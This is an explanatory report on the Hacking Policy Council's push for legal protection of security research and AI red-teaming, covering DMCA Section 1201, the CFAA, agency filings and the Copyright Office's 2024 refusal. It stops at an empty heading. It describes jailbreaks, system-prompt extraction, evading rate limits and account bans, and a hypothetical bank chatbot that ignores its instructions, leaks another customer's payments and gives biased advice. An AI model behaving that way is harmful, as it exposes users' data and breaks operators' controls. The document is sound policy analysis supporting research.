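# The Hacking Policy Council and legal protection for security research and AI red-teaming

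## What is the Hacking Policy Council, and which laws does it want changed?

The Hacking Policy Council is a coalition of technology and security companies that asks governments to protect people who look for flaws in computer systems in good faith. These people, often called ethical hackers, probe software, devices and websites for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and report them so that the maker can fix them. Some are employees or hired testers, while others work on their own initiative, sometimes for a bug bounty, a company's reward for reporting a flaw. The first steps of honest testing look much like those of a break-in, and US laws on copyright and computer access do not always distinguish between the two. Since late 2023 the council has sought the same protection for AI red-teaming, the practice of probing an AI system, often with adversarial inputs, to find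 flaws and harmful or unwanted outputs.

### Members, goals and methods

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a think tank in Washington, launched the council on 13 April 2023. Its six founding companies were Google, Intel, HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and Luta Security. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti run platforms on which other companies offer bounties. Luta Security is the firm of Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure. The Belgian company Intigriti (2023) described itself as the only founder from the European Union.

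In its launch announcement the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2023) gave the council four goals:

- a more favorable legal environment for security research, bug bounties, vulnerability disclosure and penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses)
- closer work between security specialists, businesses and policymakers
- no new legal restrictions on research or disclosure
- wider use of vulnerability disclosure policies, the published rules under which outsiders may test an organization's systems and report flaws

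The Hacking Policy Council still lists these four goals, but two of them now cover AI red-teaming, one to protect it and the other to keep it free of new restrictions. The first goal no longer mentions "independent repair for security," though the council's description of itself still does.

Microsoft and the security company Trend Micro now have seats on the council's advisory committee, alongside people from Intel, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti. Charley Snyder, who took Google's seat in 2023, is still on it. Moussouris is not on the committee, which leaves Luta Security as the only founding member without a seat. Luta may still be a member of the council, since *Advocacy and Activism*, a page from the researcher-protection project disclose.io, lists it among eight member companies.

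The council mainly files public comments on agencies' proposed rules and draft standards. These comments make up most of the 41 entries on its list of work from March 2023 to October 2026. It also publishes position statements, such as one from August 2023 on how US states should decide whether to bring charges against researchers. In May 2023 it joined a letter to the Treasury office that administers sanctions. At that year's DEF CON, a hacker conference, it ran a workshop to train security professionals to send official feedback to policymakers. Its work has shifted toward proceedings outside the US over time, and only one of the six entries for 2026 concerns a US proceeding.

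Members also meet officials in person. Before the launch, they had met European Union officials about a proposed cybersecurity law, according to Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023). In late 2026, the Hacking Policy Council asked a "Task Force" to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations and to deal directly with the council as a stakeholder. This was probably the White House's AI task force. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that it had adopted its charter by mid-October.

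### Who runs it, and who pays

The council's first coordinator was Harley Geiger, an attorney at the law firm Venable. The firm had set up the Center as a nonprofit in 2017, according to TechTarget's *Hacking Policy Council launches, aims to improve bug disclosure*. Geiger had earlier been senior director for public policy at the security company Rapid7, according to a 2023 speaker biography from the digital-rights group EFF. Before that, Geiger was a congressional counsel who drafted Aaron's Law, a bill to narrow the main federal anti-hacking statute.

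Geiger still led the council in September 2024, judging by a conference biography, PCI Security Standards Council's *Harley Geiger*. By November 2026 the council's page named Bri Law as coordinator and did not list Geiger. Law is deputy coordinator of the Center and a senior project manager at Venable, according to the staff profile Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Bri Law*, so the post has passed from one Venable employee to another. The Org's *Harley Geiger* lists Geiger as director of cybersecurity policy at Adobe. That would explain the change, but the profile is unofficial and therefore weak evidence.

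The council's funding is less clear. Its page gives no budget and does not mention dues. Axios called the council "Google-backed", but the only money it described was an unspecified amount of seed funding from Google that went to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a different body that the Center announced on the same day.

It is easy to confuse the two. The council tries to change the law, while the fund helps to pay the lawyers of researchers whom someone is already threatening under it. The fund is a separate nonprofit with its own board. It makes grants and does not represent anyone in court. An applicant has to show financial need and good faith, and the board votes on each case. Google also promised to quadruple-match any bounties that researchers donated from its own program, as CyberScoop's *New hacker advocacy group seeks to protect work of security researchers* reported.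 Donors from the cryptocurrency industry have since added money earmarked for researchers who follow a particular safe-harbor agreement, according to Dark Reading's *Legal defense fund covers crypto hacks*. (A safe harbor is a rule or promise that shields a person from liability if stated conditions are met.)

For example, in 2025 the fund gave $20,000 to three computer science students at the University of Malta. In 2022 they and a lecturer had found several vulnerabilities in a student scheduling app and told its developers. The students were arrested and charged under Malta's Computer Misuse Act, and faced possible fines and prison. By the time of the grant they had a presidential pardon but were still waiting for a final court date, according to MaltaDaily's *Washington's SRLDF Awards $20,000 To Maltese Student Hackers*.

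The fund and the council are formally separate, but they share people. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd and sits on the council's advisory committee, joined the fund's board in March 2026. *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* (Ellis, 2026) announced that Jen Ellis, a board member of the Center, joined that month too. Geiger is also on the fund's board, so three of its five members have past or present ties to the council or its host.

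### Whose interests it represents

At the launch, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that "there are advocacy groups for reptile owners but not hackers", and that the council would fill the gap. The council's members are companies, however, and its advisory committee reserves no seat for researchers who work alone. When Axios raised the difficulty of speaking for such a large and scattered community, Geiger answered that the council would focus on community engagement so that well-intentioned hackers felt properly represented in its recommendations.

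The members have a commercial stake. Bounty platforms make money when organizations invite outsiders to test their systems, and clearer legal protection should bring in more organizations and more testers. Some members are also customers of other members; HackerOne (2023) listed Google and Microsoft among its clients. Both companies build the kind of AI systems that outside researchers want to test, so a right to test without permission would apply to their own products. The council acknowledged part of this in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, saying that many of its members were deeply involved in deploying, testing and red-teaming AI.

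The companies and the researchers want much the same thing on legal risk, but they are more likely to disagree about who controls a researcher's findings. TechTarget's report on the launch noted a long-standing complaint that many bounty programs forbid researchers to publish the flaws they submit, so researchers get no public credit and users never learn of the risk. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both let clients run private programs on such terms. OpenAI had opened a bounty program with such a ban two days before the council's launch, and Moussouris, then on the council's advisory committee, called the decision "shortsighted". Cohen replied for HackerOne that it always advises customers to be as transparent as possible, but that some organizations and industries are more comfortable with disclosure than others. The complaint in the article was about the platforms and their clients, not the council,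 but none of the council's four goals mentions the secrecy terms in bounty contracts.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Two federal statutes matter most for the council's case in the United States. The first is a copyright law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It forbids circumventing a technological protection measure (TPM), a technical lock such as encryption or a password check that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking largely of pirated films and music, but software is also a copyrighted work, and most modern devices run on it. The ban therefore covers locked software even on a device the researcher owns, which is central to the complaint in Rapid7's *Thawing Out the Chilling Effect Of DMCA Section 1201* (2021). As written, the ban applies only where there is a lock, and getting past the lock is a violation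 even if the person copies nothing.

Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions from the ban every three years, in a process called the triennial rulemaking. The exemptions are for otherwise lawful uses of copyrighted works that the ban obstructs. People petition for an exemption and submit evidence, opponents respond, and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommends a decision. An exemption lapses at the next rulemaking unless the Librarian renews it. In December 2023 the council filed comments supporting someone else's petition to exempt research on generative AI. The Librarian refused the exemption in 2024.

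Security researchers got their first exemption in 2015, with testimony from Rapid7's researchers among the evidence. The exemption was narrow, but the 2018 cycle extended it to many more types of device. In that cycle, the Copyright Office also agreed that researchers should not be liable for what third parties do with their results.

Until 2021, the exemption protected only research that did not "violate any applicable law" anywhere in the world. A researcher who broke an unrelated rule while testing a device could lose the copyright protection as well. Rapid7's examples included the electrical code and China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities. The federal anti-hacking statute posed the greatest risk because its limits are so unclear that a researcher might breach it without knowing. One disputed act could then create liability under both that statute and copyright law. In October 2021,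 the Copyright Office replaced the condition with a warning that researchers may still be liable under other laws, to which the exemption is no defense.

Rapid7's account comes from an interested party, since the company had campaigned for this wording. But Rapid7 wrote that the effort would probably have failed without the Justice Department's support.

By design, the exemption does not cover circumvention tools. Section 1201 separately bans making and distributing them, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. An exempt researcher can therefore still face legal risk over the software used to break a digital lock.

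### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The second statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. Among other things, it makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. It also allows victims to sue if the losses are large enough. A researcher who tests someone else's server without permission risks both prosecution and a lawsuit, whatever the motive.

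In 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, which means testing a system for security flaws in order to get them fixed, in a way designed to avoid harm. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. At the council's launch, Eric Goldstein, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, cited the policy as a sign that relations between the government and researchers were improving. But the policy only instructs the department's own lawyers. Congress has not changed the statute to match, and a later attorney general could withdraw the policy.

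It also has no effect on anyone outside the department. Private companies kept threatening researchers after 2022, CyberScoop reported, and state hacking laws tend to be broader than the federal one. As an example of a state threat, CyberScoop cited Missouri's governor, who threatened a journalist in the state over an article about a vulnerability in a state website's source code.

### How the laws apply to one device

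Suppose a researcher buys an internet-connected door lock and wants to know whether a burglar could open it remotely. The manufacturer has encrypted the lock's software. When she defeats the encryption to read the code, she circumvents a technological protection measure (TPM), so Section 1201 applies even though she owns the lock. The security research exemption covers her if she works in good faith and takes care to avoid harm. It does not cover publishing the program she wrote to defeat the encryption, because that counts as distributing a tool.

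In the code she finds a password that the manufacturer left there by mistake. It looks like the password to the company's server, which controls every lock it has sold, and she logs in to check. This is her riskiest step legally, because the server belongs to someone else, so the CFAA applies and the copyright exemption is no defense. Under the 2022 policy, a federal prosecutor should decline to charge her if she looks no further than she needs to and damages nothing. The policy doesn't stop a state prosecutor from charging her under state law or the company from suing her.

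She reports the flaw. If the company has a disclosure policy that authorizes this kind of testing, her position is much better, because it is hard to call access unauthorized when the owner has permitted it. HackerOne offers its clients a standard safe-harbor statement for this purpose. But a company can make promises only for itself, and it can attach conditions. If she reports through a private bounty program, the program's terms may forbid her to publish. If she publishes anyway, she risks a claim for breach of contract, and neither the exemption nor the charging policy protects her from that. She may also breach a contract by taking the software apart, if the terms of use she accepted when she set up the door lock forbid it.

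A researcher who receives a lawyer's letter and cannot afford to respond can apply to the defense fund. These protections are for people who find security flaws. If she had instead tested a chatbot and found that it treated one group of users worse than another, she would first have to show that her work was security research.

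## Why does the council say AI red-teaming lacks legal protection, and what has it asked federal agencies to do?

The council argues that the main US protections for good-faith testers cover only security flaws, and that many faults in AI systems are not security flaws. It made this argument on 12 December 2023 in a white paper, *AI red teaming - Legal clarity and protections needed*. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had issued Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many tasks on AI safety.

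### The argument

Security specialists usually use "red-teaming" to mean imitating an attacker to test an organization's defenses. The executive order defined AI red-teaming more broadly, as structured testing for flaws, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and did not require testers to act like attackers. In a commentary for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, Harley Geiger, then the council's coordinator, and Tanvi Chopra were glad that the government saw value in such tests, but they found discussion of independent testers "glaringly missing" from the order.

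Geiger and Chopra call one common kind of test "guardrail hacking". The tester writes prompts that get a model past the limits its developer set, so that it produces discriminatory remarks, harmful advice or wrong calculations. The White House had already encouraged this kind of testing by endorsing a public red-teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023, where Geiger and other council members were among the judges.

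Existing legal protections, however, depend heavily on the word "security", which limits the scope of the copyright exemption for researchers, the Justice Department's policy on charging hackers and the liability shield in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. A tester who gets a chatbot to produce slurs, false statements or intimate images has found something wrong with it, but not necessarily a way to break in. So she could be protected for one finding but not the next, even if she behaved identically both times. The council uses the term "AI trustworthiness research" for good-faith testing of AI for bias and other harmful outputs, whether or not they are security flaws.

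The white paper asked governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites this line in support of a similar proposal. Geiger and Chopra wanted agencies first to say how far existing protections reach, and then to fill any gap. Geiger was firmer at a later workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where, according to Princeton CITP, he said that laws need to cover risks such as bias and toxicity explicitly.

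In security, researchers customarily give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the company does not retaliate. The white paper also asked companies to "eventually" follow these norms for AI misalignment, a mild request from a council whose members include AI developers.

### One session, two findings

Suppose a customer tests her bank's chatbot from her own account. She writes a prompt that makes it ignore the bank's instructions. She then asks it twenty times whether someone should apply for a mortgage, changing only the person's name, and it discourages people whose names are common in one ethnic group. When she asks for another customer's recent payments, the chatbot lists them. She stops there and reports both problems to the bank.

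The leaked payments are plainly a security flaw, but the mortgage advice probably isn't, even though she got both with the same account and prompt.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy on the CFAA protects good-faith security research, which it defines as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The leak fits that wording, but the mortgage advice does not. Because she was looking for both kinds of flaw, the policy might not protect even her research into the leak if "solely" is read strictly.

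A prosecution over the mortgage questions is still unlikely. Under the 2022 policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough by itself for a charge. It is unsettled whether getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions counts as unauthorized access, and Longpre and colleagues call the legal analysis of such attacks complicated. But the bank could still sue her, and she could not point to any official statement that her kind of testing is acceptable.

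The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is relevant to her report, not to the test. Congress wrote it to let people and companies share information about cyber threats, including security vulnerabilities, without being sued for doing so. A report on the leaked payments could qualify. A report on biased mortgage advice describes no threat to a computer system, so the act probably wouldn't protect her if the chatbot's supplier sued her for sending it. Geiger and Chopra treated the act's reach as an open question that agencies should answer.

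A typical company disclosure policy would also separate the two findings. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that the few safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized account access. The developers' usage policies banned much of what a trustworthiness tester does, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, so a tester with two purposes would have the same trouble as under the charging policy. Anthropic and Meta also made the final decision on who was acting in good faith.

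OpenAI went further than the others by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* also found that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection.

### Filings to federal agencies

Under the executive order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write guidelines for AI red-teaming, and in December it asked the public for suggestions (NIST, 2023). The Hacking Policy Council replied on 2 February 2024, the last day for comments. It called testing a key safeguard against poor security, discrimination, bias and inaccuracy, but said that testing should be only one part of a program that also includes risk assessment and plans for incidents. Mitchell (2024) reported that the comments emphasized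 the distinction between security and non-security testing.

In July 2024 NIST published a risk-management profile for generative AI that describes red-teaming by ordinary users as well as experts. This is close to the broad view of testing that the council favored, but it is weak evidence of the council's influence because NIST had asked the whole public for comments. NIST's guidance is also voluntary. It may lead companies to welcome outside testers, but it cannot protect testers from lawsuits or prosecution.

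On 9 September 2024 the council commented on another NIST document that came out of the order. NIST (2024) had requested comments on a draft about the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which are powerful general-purpose models that people could also use to cause serious harm. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the center's own earlier feedback, so outside comments may well have affected the text, but it is unclear what the council's comments contributed.

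The council sent its third filing, on 10 October 2024, to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau had proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The government would have learned more about what developers find, but the rule would not have protected outsiders who test the same models.

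President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as HackerOne's *Promotion of AI Use by Government and Enhancing Security Are Key Themes* notes. The revocation left NIST's existing publications in place, and the misuse draft was still attracting comments in March 2025. But the order no longer required any agency to continue, and the reporting rule was still only a proposal. The council also lost the useful argument that the president's own definition of red-teaming included tests for discriminatory outputs.

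On 15 March 2025, the council sent the new administration comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, then in preparation. HackerOne responded separately and included red-teaming among its main recommendations. The final plan, published in July 2025, proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, but it offered no legal protection to people who test without an invitation. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, which suggests that officials would now be less receptive to a request to protect bias testing.

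The Hacking Policy Council lists no filings to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on AI accountability or open-weight models, and none to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

The council's list of filings omits its comments on NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarizes the comments, which apparently date from early 2026. The council asked NIST to separate cybersecurity risks from trustworthiness problems such as bias and hallucinations, because people find, confirm, fix and disclose them in different ways. It added that organizations may need separate processes for the two.

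This is compatible with the white paper, since two kinds of tester can deserve the same protection even if their findings need different treatment. But a legal test of good faith would be harder to apply where the two sides cannot agree that there is a flaw. The bank can confirm a data leak by repeating the prompt, whereas it may dispute whether twenty answers about mortgages amount to bias.

The summary also refers to protecting researchers who conduct "authorized, good-faith testing". That wording is narrower than the white paper's, which covered independent testers, many of whom have no authorization. The difference may only reflect the profile's purpose, since organizations would use it to manage their own systems.

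### Evidence that researchers hold back

The council's case assumes that legal uncertainty has a chilling effect, meaning that it discourages useful testing. Longpre and colleagues looked for this effect in informal discussions among themselves and with others who test generative AI. They describe researchers who waited to see what happened to the first people to try a test, chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the work had concentrated on models from OpenAI and Meta, and Meta's appealed partly because researchers could download and test them without the risk of losing an account.

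They also knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they do describe the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

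This is good evidence that some researchers hold back, but it doesn't show how many. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who chose not to do safety research or were deterred by the legal risk. Leaving them out could make the problem look smaller than it is, but the sample also includes the authors, who were campaigning for a remedy. The paper is also not entirely separate from the council's advocacy, since it cites the white paper and thanks Geiger for feedback.

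Most of the harm that Longpre and colleagues document is the loss of accounts. A company can suspend a tester under its terms of service, without relying on the CFAA or copyright law. Midjourney could still close the artist's account even if the Justice Department rewrote its charging policy. Longpre and colleagues therefore want companies to make two promises. With a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research under its disclosure policy. With a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize their accounts and would offer an appeal when it did.

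More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting these safe harbors. The letter, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said that security research has voluntary protections from companies and legal protections from the Justice Department, while trustworthiness and safety research on AI "has few such protections". The signatures show that many people agreed with the letter, but they are not further evidence that researchers are holding back.

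### The risk of misuse

Companies ban jailbreaks because people can use them to extract dangerous information, such as instructions for a weapon. If the law protected researchers who use jailbreaks, someone caught doing this could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what testers do, not on who they are. Testers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules or the law would get no additional protection.

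The reply is convincing for lawsuits and prosecutions, because courts examine the evidence afterward. It is less convincing for suspensions, because a company may have to decide quickly whether to cut off a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance through a university or another trusted body, with an independent reviewer for appeals. They concede that it is hard to tell researchers from attackers without notably burdening developers, and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

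The worry is also more serious for some tests than for others. Someone who falsely claims to be studying bias gains very little, but someone who obtains a working recipe for a weapon keeps it, whatever a reviewer later decides. Some outputs, particularly images and video, are illegal to generate in certain countries even for research. Companies cannot waive criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

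### The Justice Department and voluntary safe harbors

HackerOne asked the Justice Department in April 2024 to widen its charging policy. In the company's letter, Cohen (2024) also asked for common expectations for independent red-teaming and for changes that would let people share information about AI trustworthiness as they do about cyber threats. By October, HackerOne (2024) had publicly thanked the department for supporting the extension of security research protections to people who identify safety and security concerns in AI models.

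The Justice Department also began revising its 2017 vulnerability disclosure framework, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. The framework is advice for organizations that want to write a disclosure policy, so a version for AI could help testers only where a company chose to follow it. Federal News Network asked whether the large AI companies would. It is unclear whether the department ever issued the revision.

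The charging policy had not changed by October 2025. In HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, Cohen wrote that the policy still focused narrowly on traditional cybersecurity testing and that no one had acted to extend protection to broader trustworthiness research. She asked the office to lead an effort across agencies to provide that protection.

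Researchers and companies have meanwhile worked on private arrangements. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Writing for Bugcrowd, one of its 34 authors listed the main elements as standard protections for researchers, better infrastructure for reports and a way to coordinate disclosure. Coordination matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. The Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* connects the proposal to the institute's older campaign to protect people who study social media platforms.

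HackerOne then launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt, on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It defines and authorizes good-faith AI research and accompanies the safe harbor for security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022. Organizations that adopt it also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work, SecurityBrief Asia reported.

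The safe harbor could help the customer who tested the bank's chatbot more than anything the agencies have done. If the bank had adopted it, the bank would have authorized her tests for bias as well as for leaks. But the safe harbor covers only AI systems that its adopter owns or controls, and many businesses build their chatbots on another company's model. If the bank did so, the safe harbor might not cover the underlying model, and the model's developer could still object to her tests.

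## Why did the Copyright Office refuse an exemption for AI research, and what did it settle?

The Copyright Office refused the exemption because it concluded that Section 1201 was not what was holding AI researchers back. Companies were closing researchers' accounts, and an exemption from the ban on circumvention would not stop them. The Office also found that several common ways of testing AI probably don't violate Section 1201. The council had asked the Office to say so if it refused the exemption.

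### From bias to trustworthiness

In August 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models, solely to study their biases. Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not speak at the hearings, so the petition's supporters made most of the case for it. The fullest account of their arguments is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the recommendation that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, sent to the Librarian of Congress.

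In the first round of comments, the council, HackerOne and a group called OpenPolicy said that bias was too narrow a subject and that the exemption should also cover other harmful outputs. The council called the whole field "AI alignment research". A group of academics that included Shayne Longpre, lead author of the safe-harbor paper, preferred "trustworthiness" as the broader and more common term. The council adopted that term in March 2024, and Weiss endorsed the wider request.

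The council and the academics met the Office on 14 August 2024. Their letter of 20 August, Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), ends with the proposed exemption, which has five clauses:

1. The exemption covers computer programs on a lawfully acquired device that runs an AI system. It also covers programs on someone else's computer, if the owner or operator authorizes the circumvention. Either way, the purpose must be "solely" good-faith AI trustworthiness research.
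2. Such research means accessing a program solely to test for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. Testers must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system more trustworthy. They may not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.
3. "Artificial intelligence" has its meaning in an existing federal statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.
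4. An "AI system" is any software, hardware, tool or other system that uses AI, even in part.
5. The exemption is no defense under other laws, including the CFAA.

The council took most of this from the existing exemption for security research. It told the Office that "trustworthiness" included security, but the definition in the second clause doesn't mention it. So a tester looking for both data leaks and bias might have had the same trouble with the word "solely" as under the Justice Department's charging policy.

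Opponents argued that the proposed text was too broad. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into disc players, so the exemption might let people break that protection. Joint Creators, a coalition of film, music, video game and news associations, said it could reach "any computer under the sun". The App Association, a trade group for software developers, feared damage to "all software markets".

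The Register partly agreed. The supporters' evidence of obstruction came from online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, so she considered only generative AI that companies run on their own servers. This resolved the concern about disc players, but it also excluded devices that researchers own.

The authorization condition in the first clause was a bigger problem. The researchers who wanted the exemption were testing companies' servers without permission. The Register noted that nobody would need an exemption if a company had authorized the testing, and the statute defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority. The condition could still have been useful where the operator and the copyright owner are different companies, as when a bank runs its chatbot on another firm's model. HackerOne briefly raised such arrangements but gave no evidence about them.

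### Four barriers to testing

Section 1201 applies only if a technical lock "effectively controls access" to a work, meaning that in ordinary use people need to supply information or apply some process, with the owner's authority, to get in. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, disabling or otherwise defeating the lock. The council named four barriers that it thought might qualify as such locks.

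Most online AI services require an account, and the council argued that a researcher who opens one intending to break the service's terms may be circumventing that requirement. DVD CCA and AACS LA replied that nobody was proposing to get past a password and that the real obstacle was a contract, which the rulemaking cannot change. At the hearing in April 2024, supporters of the exemption accepted that terms of service are not themselves a technical lock.

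The Register must by law consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which gave the next opinion. In its letter of 24 September, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA concluded that a researcher with an account has not circumvented anything, even if the company would have refused her the account had it known her plans. The Register agreed. Hacking a login system would count as circumvention, but most district courts have held that using a valid password, even without permission, does not.

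The council based its argument about suspended accounts on the case of Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly suspended and who opened two more accounts to finish the project. It argued that the suspension was a technical lock and that opening a new account circumvented it. Geiger told the hearing that a suspended researcher might need a new email address, credit card and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

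Joint Creators answered that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Office cannot release anyone from a contract. NTIA didn't accept the council's theory either. It reasoned that Southen had a valid account each time, and that if using those accounts were circumvention, anyone who rejoined an online service after a ban could be liable under Section 1201, perhaps criminally. The Register reached the same conclusion but added that she was not approving the conduct.

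She also found that the case did not show the claimed harm. Southen had completed the work, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had ever threatened a claim under Section 1201. The company had added a warning of legal action to its terms, and the council and the academics presented the warning as a threat against people who get around access restrictions. But the passage they quoted is about users who knowingly infringe someone else's intellectual property and cost Midjourney money, not users who open a second account.

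Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, were the weakest of the four. The council said that researchers get past them by changing IP addresses, opening another account or using automated backoff, in which a program waits longer after each refusal. DVD CCA and AACS LA doubted that such limits control access to an AI model. NTIA agreed, because a limit takes effect only after the user has access. The Register added that a rate limit only requires people to slow down, not to supply something as a lock does. She thought backoff was closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. She was less sure about changing IP addresses, and relied there on a court decision about a website that had blocked some internet providers but remained open to visitors from others.

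The main disagreement was about filters on what users type and what the model answers. The council regarded these filters as technical measures that researchers bypass with jailbreak prompts. DVD CCA and AACS LA said that bypassing a filter gives the user no more access to the copyrighted work than before. NTIA thought some jailbreaks count as circumvention. Its example was the system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. The prompt may be a copyrighted work, and if the operator has trained the model not to reveal it, a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak has circumvented an access control.

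The Register disagreed, reasoning that a safeguard of this kind needs no key because an almost infinite variety of ordinary prompts will pass through it. In one study the council cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, so the prompt does not disable anything. She reached the same conclusion about fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), partly because even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

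The Register's reasoning is convincing for most bias tests, because a researcher who gets a chatbot to produce a slur wants only the output and gains no access to protected software. It is less convincing for NTIA's example, in which the hidden text is itself the protected work. She said only that jailbreaking "as described in the record" was unlikely to be circumvention, so a researcher who extracts a system prompt has less reassurance than one who elicits a biased answer.

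### Why official support was not enough

Others in the federal government had supported protection. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in April 2024 that research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt, as security research is, and acknowledged that the existing exemption might not be broad enough. In May, Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider expanding that exemption to cover research into safety flaws, including bias, if the research showed clear signs of good faith. NTIA supported a new exemption based on the council's text, but without the condition that testers own the device or have the operator's authorization.

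The Register accepted much of their case. She called the research valuable and found that it was probably fair use, so copyright law would permit whatever copying it involved. But that was not enough for an exemption, because supporters must also show that the ban itself is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years, according to the final rule (Federal Register, 2024).

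They had little direct evidence of this. The council cited a jailbreak study in which researchers ran only a small experiment on Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, because of its rate limits and the risk of suspension. The researchers never said they would have evaded Baidu's controls if Section 1201 had allowed it, and they did not report any trouble testing systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

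The Register used the paper by Longpre and colleagues against the exemption, quoting its statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" to show that the platforms' control was the real obstacle. She found no example in the paper of anyone dropping a project because of Section 1201, and no support for its claim that suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

The supporters relied instead on the open letter calling for safe harbors. They said it showed a broad chilling effect, and the Hacking Policy Council and the Joint Academic Researchers noted that the Office had not insisted on evidence of lawsuits or threatening letters in earlier cycles. NTIA found this persuasive. It added that a contract banning research does not make Section 1201 harmless, because breaking the contract may carry a much lower penalty than violating Section 1201.

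The Register agreed that lawsuits and threats are not always necessary. But she doubted that researchers could be liable under Section 1201, so she wanted at least one concrete example. That standard is hard to meet because people who quietly abandon a project rarely leave evidence. Still, the supporters had the names of hundreds of worried researchers and did not produce one who had stopped because of this law.

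The council's condition made the exemption useless for testing a company's chatbot without permission. NTIA's version of the text would have solved that problem, but the Register would probably have found an exemption without the condition too broad. She had "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers. She would also have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of running their models for uninvited testers, which might affect free services.

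As a fallback, NTIA had also suggested that the Office read the existing security exemption to cover some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased output may itself be a "security flaw". The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because it contains the same condition about ownership or authorization.

### The council's two-way request

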